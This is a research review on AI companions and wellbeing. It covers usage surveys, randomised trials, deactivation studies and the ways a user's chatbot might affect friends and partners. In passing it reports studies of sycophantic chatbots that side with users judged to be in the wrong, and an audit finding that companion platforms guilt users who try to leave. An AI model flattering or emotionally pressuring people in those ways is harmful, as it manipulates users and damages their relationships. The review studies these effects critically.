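# Measuring how mass use of AI companions affects wellbeing across social networks

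## AI companions, social networks and wellbeing

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Nearly all research on companions is about their effects on users, such as whether they feel more or less lonely after a week, a month or a year. But when users confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, partner or classmate, that person could be affected too. If a third of the pupils in a school confide in chatbots, the other two thirds might lose confidants, find their friends calmer and easier company, or notice no difference. Researchers have hardly begun to measure these effects.

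A third is a realistic estimate of the share of children who have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. It found that 86% used AI in some form and 37% of those users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children. The same calculation gives about 44% for 16- and 17-year-olds. Most of them do this rarely, though, and only 5% of the AI users discussed their feelings with it every day.

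### What counts as a companion

Some companies sell chatbots specifically as companions. Connecticut Public (2025) named Replika, Nomi, CHAI and Character.AI in a report on teenagers' use of them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how people on Character.AI talk to personas such as fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, some of which users have written themselves.

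Most AI companionship happens on general assistants rather than dedicated companion apps. For Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 American adults who use the internet and identified 1,000 "companion users". In the previous six months, 83% of this group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. When asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT and 1% named Character.AI (Rainie and Husser, 2026). A study that recruits only from dedicated apps therefore covers a small part of AI companionship.

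It is therefore sensible to define AI companions by how people use them rather than by product label. This definition is awkward because the same chatbot can be a companion to one person and a homework helper to another, or both to the same person within an hour. When Zhang and colleagues asked 331 people who were still using chatbots after about a year to describe the relationship in their own words, 180 described more than one kind of use.

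### How many people use one

In the widest recent survey, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the typical young companion user has friends.

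Figures for American adults are much lower. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In that survey, 10% of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Both uses are much more common among younger adults, with 20% of those under 30 using chatbots for support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Among teenagers, Pew found that 12% use AI for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (reported in Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

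Elon University counts 27% of online adults as companion users, while Pew finds that 4% use chatbots for companionship, mostly because Elon defined companion use more broadly. It included anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was to amuse or entertain themselves. Two thirds of these users had done that, while only 20% had turned to AI when they felt lonely and 32% had used it to discuss their feelings. The last two groups make up about 5% and 9% of online adults, very close to Pew's 4% and 10%.

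Headline figures for young people also cover more than companionship. In 2025 Common Sense Media described AI companions to American 13- to 17-year-olds as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and its announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), led with the share who had ever tried one. The full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), found that 33% used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes practising conversation and role-play as well as friendship and romance. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. The newest American headline figure, in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*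 (2026), combines chatbots and companions in one question, so it doesn't separate children who ask a chatbot factual questions from those who have a digital best friend.

Question wording probably doesn't fully explain why Gallup's 33% is nearly five times Pew's 7% for American adults under 30. The two groups also differ in age and country, and young people in the United States, Canada and Britain reported the least interest in AI of anyone in the Gallup study. Estimates of romantic use are the least settled. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married regularly talk to chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. The Elon figures imply that about 2% of online adults had used AI for romantic chat in six months, and the share was not much higher among the young. For a study of wellbeing, a fair working estimate is that 4% to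 10% of American adults seek company or support from AI, and that roughly a third of teenagers have tried something similar at least once.

### Networks, comparisons and units

Researchers define a social network as a set of people and the ties between them, such as friendships, marriages, or a shared office or flat. They can map a simple network in a school class by asking every pupil to name their closest friends, then drawing a line from each pupil to each friend named. Some lines will run only one way, when a pupil names someone who doesn't name them back.

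Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Ana became lonelier after Ben started confiding in a chatbot. Ana is then the focal person, the one whose outcome the study tries to explain, and Ben is her contact. Turn the question round, to ask what Ana's habits do to Ben, and the roles swap. (Older papers call the two the "ego" and the "alter".)

It is hard to tell whether Ben's chatbot contributed to Ana's loneliness, or even whether it affected Ben himself. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. AI companionship may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out AI companions, or some other factor may cause both, which statisticians call confounding. For example, a boy whose family moves to a new town loses his friends and has long evenings to fill. The move makes him lonelier than his new classmates and also leads him to talk to a chatbot more than they do.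 The Gallup researchers said their data could not tell these explanations apart, and Common Sense Media gave the same warning about its own figures.

Random assignment is the standard remedy for confounding. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each pupil spends a month with or without a companion app. Pupils who have just moved house, or who are shy, popular or unhappy, will then be split roughly equally between the two groups. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the app is the likely reason. Several teams have run such trials on users. The great advantage of random assignment over statistical adjustment is that researchers don't have to list the possible confounders, whereas adjustment can correct only for what somebody measured.

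Comparing studies also requires a common unit. One well-known loneliness questionnaire runs from 20 to 80 points and the usual life-satisfaction question from 0 to 10, so a change of two points is trivial on the first and large on the second. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores differ from one another. Men's heights, for example, have an SD of about 7 centimetres, and roughly two thirds of men are within that distance of the average. An effect of 0.1 SD on height would be 7 millimetres. On a wellbeing scale with a bell-shaped spread of scores, the same 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to a score higher than about 54% of it. A change that small is hard to notice in one person but can matter if it happens to millions.

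Any study reaches only some of the people it is about, and a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users considered their chatbot a friend, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the interval runs from about 27% to 35%.

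Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI one SD more intensively at the start of their study used chatbots 0.43 SD more intensively about a year later (interval 0.31 to 0.54). That range is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation. The corresponding estimate for people who disclosed more about themselves at the start was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to 0.07). That range includes zero, so there may be no association, and any true association is unlikely to be much larger than a tenth of an SD in either direction.

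A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The Elon survey's margin of error was under four percentage points, but counting people who had turned to a chatbot when lonely, instead of everyone who had used one for entertainment, lowered the figure from 27% to 5%.

### Four outcomes under one word

"Wellbeing" covers several measurements that people easily confuse. Momentary mood is how someone feels now or today, and researchers often measure it by sending questions to people's phones several times a day. Loneliness is distress at a gap between the company a person has and the company they want, so it doesn't depend only on how much time they spend with others. Life satisfaction is a person's considered judgement of their life as a whole, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. Depression symptoms include poor sleep, low energy and loss of interest. The PHQ-9, a common questionnaire,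 asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. A high score is a reason to see a doctor, but it is not a diagnosis.

Mood, loneliness and life satisfaction need not move together. A girl who quarrels with a friend might talk it over with a chatbot and feel better by bedtime. She may be lonelier by spring if feeling better means she never calls the friend, or less lonely if the chatbot helps her find the words for an apology. In either case, her rating of her life might not change, because it also depends on her family, her health and her marks.

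The surveys suggest that what brings relief in the moment may not reduce loneliness over the longer run. In the Gallup study, young people who scrolled through videos when they felt lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet the people who felt lonely less often were the ones with strong in-person friendships. Elon's finding that 77% of companion users often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI calls for similar caution, because it describes their mood in the minutes afterwards.

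The differences can also vary in size across outcomes. In Common Sense Media's March survey of children, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Average happiness with life, on a scale of 0 to 10, was 7.9 for daily users and 8.5 for children who never used AI, and more than 80% of daily users still gave a score of 7 or higher. Some studies combine several outcomes into one wellbeing score, which is a steadier measure, but a rise in one outcome can then hide a fall in another.

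### From users to everyone else

The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes how Lindsey Hall, a writer in Texas, discovered that her boyfriend had been venting about their relationship to ChatGPT and had told it that he was not proud of her. She said it felt like dating both him and a robot. The article also cites a YouGov poll in which 13% of American adults said they had shared a secret or problem with a chatbot that they had told no human. A survey of companion users would have measured the boyfriend's wellbeing but not Hall's. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans whether chatbots help or hurt their own happiness and relationships, the most common answer was neither. Those answers also cover only each person's view of their own life.

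People in Hall's position may well outnumber the users. If every pupil in the school example has five close friends, and a third of the pupils, scattered at random, confide in chatbots, the chance that none of a pupil's five friends does so is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. So 87% of the pupils who never confide in a chatbot have at least one close friend who does. If the share of users is instead 10%, Pew's figure for adults, 41% of non-users have such a friend. Users are probably more likely to be friends with each other, which would lower both percentages somewhat.

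Small effects on the many people who don't use AI companions can outweigh larger effects on those who do. Suppose a school has 300 pupils, and the 100 users each gain 0.1 SD in life satisfaction. If the other 200 each lose 0.05 SD because a friend has less time for them, the school's average does not change. If they each gain 0.05 SD because their friends are in better spirits, the school's average rises by twice as much as it would from the users' gains alone. A trial that measured only the users would find the same 0.1 SD gain in both cases.

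Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because some of the non-users may be friends of the users. Suppose that confiding in chatbots had no effect on the pupils who did it but made their friends at school lonelier. Users would then appear better off than non-users, and a researcher would record a benefit even though no pupil was better off and some were worse off.

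## What studies of companion users have found

In studies that give people a chatbot to talk to for a few weeks, participants often feel better right after a conversation but are usually no less lonely at the end. When researchers paid regular ChatGPT users to go without AI for two weeks, the users became slightly less lonely. In surveys that follow people for about a year, those who rely most on chatbots for company tend to end up a little lonelier or less happy. The studies compared chatbots with different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

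### Trials that give people a chatbot

The most favorable findings on companions come from studies of short-term relief. De Freitas, Uguralp and Puntoni (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person, and better than anything else the researchers tested. Participants tended to underestimate how much it helped.

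Relief of this kind could build up with daily use or fade within a day. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot?*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) ran a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. One group chatted every day with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had built to act like a caring friend. Another group texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

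UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, did no more to reduce loneliness than writing in a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

Sam's messages contained more signs of empathy than the other students' messages, so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Li's explanation is that people also need to give support, and participants were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. The trial didn't test that idea separately, and a simpler possibility is that a fellow student can become a friend. The students who had texted a person were the most likely to carry on after the study ended. The researchers stress that Sam did no harm, and that a companion might be worth more to isolated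 older people than to students with hundreds of possible friends nearby.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. Both activities are solitary, involve typing and give people a small daily ritual, so a difference between the groups would probably come from the conversation itself. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots to prove that they had kept up the activity.

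The Replika and word-game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score that covers friendships, family relationships and a sense of belonging. The Replika group reported wanting company and support more than the word-game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing for at least a few days, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. Most people assigned a companion by a researcher don't seem to want it much, so those who seek one out and keep it for a year are unusual.

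This trial was probably too small to detect a rise or fall in loneliness of 0.1 or 0.2 SD from using Replika. It ended with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so a simple comparison between them has a margin of error of about 0.3 SD in either direction.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe an earlier five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues. Chandra's team encouraged 89 people to talk to a general chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

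### Trials that compare one chatbot with another

Three larger trials mainly tested which kinds of chatbot are better for people, rather than whether people are better off using one at all.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Everyone talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Neither the format nor the topic made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

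Participants who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. But Fang and colleagues randomised the version and let participants decide how much to use it beyond a required minimum. Someone having a miserable month might well have talked to ChatGPT for longer, so, as in a survey, this link doesn't show that heavier use made people worse off. Participants as a whole also reported slightly less loneliness and slightly less socialising by the end. Guingrich and Graziano point out that, because every group had a chatbot, nobody could tell whether ChatGPT caused these changes or whether the whole population was changing in the same way.

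Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth much more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to push its replies towards or away from seeking a relationship with the user. At the warm end, the model joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal. The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults. Each talked to one of five versions about either their emotional life or British government policy, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

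After a month, people with the warmer versions were no better or worse off than people with the colder ones. The difference was 0.00 SD for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health, which combined loneliness and social connection (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These null results are much more informative than the Replika trial's because the intervals make an effect above a tenth of an SD unlikely.

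Users of the warmer versions were in a slightly better mood after a conversation, though this advantage shrank over the month. They were also sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. This evidence suggests that a month is long enough to make people want more AI companionship, even without any improvement in their wellbeing.

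Kirk and colleagues also found that people who discussed emotional topics with the AI for a month ended it in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). This may be because discussing policy with a chatbot is mildly good for people, rather than because confiding in one is harmful. Compared with a separate sample of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, the emotional-topics group was no different, while the policy group was better off. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two samples, so the samples may have differed for other reasons.

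The third trial varied how readily the chatbot agreed with people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Some discussed personal dilemmas in 12 conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever they thought. Others had a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

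People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). Both groups spent as much time with other people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and the researchers suggest that friends and family seemed worse by comparison. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so this finding needs to be replicated.

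It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Comparing both with the group that had no chatbot could in principle show which happened, but that group completed only the first and last surveys, and the main results compare the chatbots with each other.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues looked more directly at whether a chatbot might replace a conversation with a friend. Participants named someone they would normally go to with a problem, then discussed the problem with a chatbot. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, they felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (0.26 SD) and expected that making the person they had named understand would take more effort (0.18 SD). The researchers did not check whether participants went on to discuss the problem with that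 person.

When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. People who choose their own companion may therefore end up with a more agreeable chatbot than a researcher would assign them.

### A trial that takes AI away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a product and randomly assign some of them to stop for a time. These participants have had months to form habits, whereas those in a trial that gives people Replika are mostly newcomers.

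Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 American ChatGPT users. They asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A one-day break makes a better comparison than no break because both groups then feel they are taking part in the same sort of study. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

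Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The published test result implies an interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. Relative to the one-day group, in-person interactions rose by 0.18 SD and social support by 0.10 SD. Emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly, and people spent about as long working as before.

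This trial mainly tested giving up a work tool, so its result does not measure the effect of giving up a companion. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations collected.

It is more interesting as evidence of displacement, which happens when people give an AI time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to a person. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some people asked relatives for recipes, for example, or brainstormed with colleagues. Seeking more contact in general came up in 18.8% of responses, and more free time or fewer distractions in 9.2%. The most common answer, at 42.3%, was that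 little or nothing had changed.

A chatbot may therefore be able to displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. If AI were crowding out time with people, though, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most from stopping, and they didn't. The gain was larger among people with older accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may be more deeply built into these users' routines.

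The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, which probably explains why 86% of the first group finished the trial but only 74% of the second. If the extra people who left the one-day group were the ones whose loneliness was improving, the two-week group would look better than it should. But to produce the whole 0.10 SD effect, those roughly 37 people would have had to improve by about 0.7 SD more than the people who stayed, which seems like a lot. The researchers also got similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for dropout.

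The difference in loneliness was still 0.16 SD two weeks after the trial among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. By then everyone was free to use AI again. The two-week group said they were using it less than the others, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. The two-week group may have kept up some new social habits. The follow-up sample was smaller and more self-selected, so the larger difference is not a sign that the effect was growing.

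### Surveys that follow users over time

Trials lasting two to four weeks can't show what happens after a year, so the evidence on longer-term effects comes from surveys. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that at any one time, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

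Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots socially more often by the next. People whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated by the survey after that, which suggests that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. However, this second finding appeared only when they used a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

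Measuring one thing before another also doesn't prove that the first caused the second. A slowly fading friendship could lead someone to a chatbot in March and leave them isolated by July, even if the chatbot made no difference. Folk and Dunn could check some such explanations because they asked about events like moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. Participants didn't use chatbots more after these events, which counts a little against the earlier example of the boy who moves to a new town. They couldn't check for changes that the survey didn't ask about.

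Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users, who are much closer to the popular picture of a companion user. They surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 about a year later. Intensity of chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, after controlling for earlier wellbeing and later use. There was a negative indirect association, because heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users a year later, and heavier users a year later had lower wellbeing. Through this path, each additional standard deviation of early use was associated with later wellbeing that was only 0.03 standard deviations lower.

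Less time with other people seemed to account for much of the link. Chatbot use that was one SD more intensive at follow-up was associated with 0.17 SD less in-person socialising, and one SD more socialising was associated with about 0.15 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of roughly −0.02 SD. This is consistent with chatbot use displacing socialising, but all three were measured in the same follow-up survey, so causation could run the other way. For example, someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then spend their evenings on Character.AI.

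An earlier paper by members of the same team, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, looked at which users do worst. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises the main result, that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. The title's suggestion that companions worsen loneliness is weakly supported, because the researchers surveyed people only once. People with few friends who badly need support would probably score low on wellbeing even without a chatbot.

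### Why the results differ

An AI companion can appear helpful, useless or harmful depending on what it is compared with. It provided about as much short-term relief as another person, but over two weeks it did no better than a journal and worse than a classmate. In ordinary life, the relevant comparison is what the user would otherwise have done. Someone who would have phoned a friend may be worse off talking to a chatbot, while someone who would have lain awake worrying may be better off. The average effect across both kinds of people could easily be near zero.

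The trials also tested small amounts of use. Fang and colleagues required at least 140 minutes over four weeks, and Guingrich and Graziano required at least 210 minutes over three. A heavy user could reach either total in a weekend. The surveys include heavy users, but those people chose to use companions heavily, and Folk and Dunn found that people turn to chatbots more after feeling isolated. Neither kind of study therefore measures the effect of heavy use on heavy users. The best way to measure it would be to deactivate companions for people who rely on them, which none of these teams did.

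Such a trial might struggle to recruit the people who matter most. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 who qualified and took part, and all 625 had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who regards a chatbot as a partner or best friend would probably refuse. Most of the other trials recruited adults who do paid online studies, and Li and colleagues recruited university students, so the results may not apply to schoolchildren.

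Dropout is a bigger problem for the surveys than for the trials. In the trials, Kirk and colleagues lost 9% of the people who began talking to their AI, Guingrich and Graziano lost 15%, and Ibrahim and colleagues lost 16% of the people with a chatbot and 10% of those without one. Only 46% of Folk and Dunn's participants answered all four surveys, and Zhang and colleagues heard back from 37% of their original sample. The missing people may have been too unhappy to reply, or may have made friends and lost interest in chatbots. Because the effects are as small as a few hundredths of an SD, either could change the estimated effect.

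Some of the apparent disagreement is due to imprecision. A 0.10 SD fall in loneliness after giving up AI is compatible with the result of a Replika trial, because that trial could not have detected an effect much smaller than 0.3 SD. Together, the trials suggest that a few weeks of light use is unlikely to have a large average effect in either direction. They do not show whether years of heavy use help or harm.

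These researchers all assigned or followed individuals, and none measured what happened to those individuals' friends, partners and families. When people in the deactivation trial asked relatives and colleagues for help, those asked may have enjoyed being needed or found it a nuisance. If Character.AI users do spend an hour less with friends because of the app, those friends also lose an hour of company unless they spend it with someone else. In Li and colleagues' trial, each student who texted a stranger gave another student company, but those who talked to Sam did not.

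## How one person's use could affect others, and how to add up the effects

Ben's chatbot can affect Ana only if it changes something about Ben, such as his free time, his mood or the way he treats people, and that change then affects her. Researchers have tested whether chatbots change their users in some of these ways, but their trials surveyed only the users, so the effect of those changes on other people is untested. Every path from one person's chatbot to another person's wellbeing is therefore conjecture, though some are much more plausible than others.

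### Lost company

The simplest way one person's use could affect another is displacement. If Ben spends Thursday evenings with a chatbot instead of with Ana, she loses his company. This makes her worse off if she wanted that company and can't replace it, but not if she is happy spending the time with someone else.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. People who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of others, and heavy Character.AI users spend less time with people in person. Zhao and colleagues point out that AI could also give people more time for friends by helping them finish work sooner. Their trial counts against this, because the difference in daily social contact between the two groups grew over the two weeks.

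But more contact for Ben might not mean more for Ana, since he could spend the extra time with colleagues. Researchers would have to ask Ana how much time she spends with Ben, how much she spends with people overall, and how lonely she is.

Ana could also see Ben as often as before but get less from him. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a companion that seems hurt or needy appeals to the same impulse that makes people look after each other. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty. Someone who uses up their patience on a chatbot may have less left for friends. De Freitas predicts that, among users who get equal comfort from a chatbot, those who feel more responsible for it will withdraw more from people,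 and he leaves this for others to test.

### Flattery and quarrels

The most careful experiments are on how chatbots change users' conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models take the user's side. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so today's chatbots may flatter users more or less than these did.

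Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that online readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. Those who read the reply that took their side were 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. In the third, 800 people chatted live with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who had the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

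If Ben has quarrelled with Ana, a chatbot like this probably makes her worse off, because he is less likely to apologise. But the experiments only compared one kind of reply with another. A chatbot that pushed back might make Ben more likely to apologise than if he had talked to nobody, which would benefit Ana.

The effect also depends on whom Ben would otherwise have asked. Participants reacted much the same way when the researchers told them that a person had written the reply, so flattery seems to harm people whether it comes from an AI or a person. The researchers used strangers on the internet as the human benchmark, and a loyal friend might well take Ben's side more often than a stranger would.

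Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that flattery changes whom people turn to. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. In the separate experiment, where people discussed a problem once and then thought about raising it with someone they knew, the effects were somewhat larger when that person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

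The same team also found more reassuring results. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about as well understood by other people as those who used the neutral one did. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's point of view less. This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings if people come away surer of themselves without thinking worse of anyone else.

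These outcomes are all feelings and intentions that users reported. Nobody asked the people they had quarrelled with whether the users had apologized. To measure this path, researchers would have to ask Ana whether Ben still confides in her and whether their arguments get resolved. Counting the hours Ana and Ben spend together would miss the effect, because the sycophantic chatbot didn't change how much time people spent with others.

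Several broader claims about how people behave are less well supported. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, suggest that people who are cold or abusive to chatbots may start treating other people that way, that humans may seem less competent by comparison, and that social skills may fade if chatbots do too much of the work. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that habits people pick up from chatbots spread from person to person. Both papers argue for research and report no tests of their own.

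### Romantic partners

Brian Willoughby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies ran the *Secret Soulmates* survey, the source of the 15% figure for romantic chatbot use. They questioned 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 9% of them often both chatted and role-played with a romantic AI companion. The researchers compared this group with everyone else, adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

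The heavy users were less likely than the others to be in highly stable relationships (about 28% against 42%) and to report good communication with their partner (74% against 82%). Yet they were more likely to be highly satisfied with their relationship (57% against 49%). The extra satisfaction was with physical intimacy.

Chatbots may be destabilising these relationships, or people in shaky relationships may be looking for company elsewhere. Willoughby and colleagues say their data can't tell which. The survey also reached only one member of each couple, so the 57% describes how satisfied the users were. Their partners might have answered quite differently, especially as at least half of regular users said they wished their partner behaved more like their AI. (The summary of the report puts this at 50% and the main text at 60%.)

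About 30% of regular users of romantic chatbots said their partner knew nothing about their use. Researchers therefore can't rely on one partner to report whether the other uses one. Both partners have to answer questions about their own use and wellbeing.

### Mood, relief and practice

Ben's chatbot could affect Ana by changing his mood. She may have a better evening if he comes home calmer after venting to it, or a worse one if it leaves him agitated. Researchers call it contagion when a change in one person's state causes a change in a contact's state. Conversations with companions improve users' mood for a while, but nobody has measured whether the people around them feel any better. A study of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, suggested that happiness spreads between friends, though critics dispute its methods.

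Effects that spread through mood are likely to be small, because each person passes on only part of the change. If the chatbot raises Ben's mood by 0.10 SD and Ana's mood rises by a tenth as much, she gains 0.01 SD. Displacement needn't shrink in this way, because Ana loses a full hour with Ben for every hour he spends with a chatbot instead of her.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that shared grief and anger after a disaster help to hold a community together and push it to act. They worry that this effect might weaken if people take their feelings to private chatbots instead. They base this on a review of other research and don't test it. Using chatbots this way could also be a relief to the people who would otherwise have had to listen.

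The person Ben phones every night may be exhausted and would be glad if a chatbot took some of the calls. Another friend may value being asked for support. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt they had talked it through enough. If those people then ask their friends for less support, the first friend could be better off and the second worse off. A study that averaged the effects on both friends might find no effect, so it would need to ask contacts how much support they give and whether they would like to give more or less.

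Companions might also help users practise difficult conversations, so that someone who rehearses an apology with a chatbot may deliver a better one. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. He calls the evidence for such benefits tentative, and this evidence again comes only from users.

### New users and model updates

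Ana might start using a companion because Ben recommends it, and she would then experience whatever effects companions have on their users, good or bad. None of the trials tracked whether participants' friends took up the same chatbot. Even modest recruitment would add up. If one in five users brings in a friend who would never otherwise have started, and one in five of those recruits does the same, and so on, 100 original users eventually become 125. To measure this, a study would have to record when each person in a network starts using a companion.

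Sometimes many friends change at once because a company has changed its product. De Freitas describes what happened on Reddit after Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI moved users from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes provoked complaints, and Replika's users expressed more sadness and loss. If Ana and Ben both use Replika, they may both be miserable that week even though neither has affected the other. This is the effect of a shared environment, an outside cause that affects connected people at the same time, and in a survey it looks much like contagion.

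People who don't use the product are the most informative here. If Ana has never used Replika and becomes lonelier just after an update changes Ben's companion, the update probably affected her through Ben.

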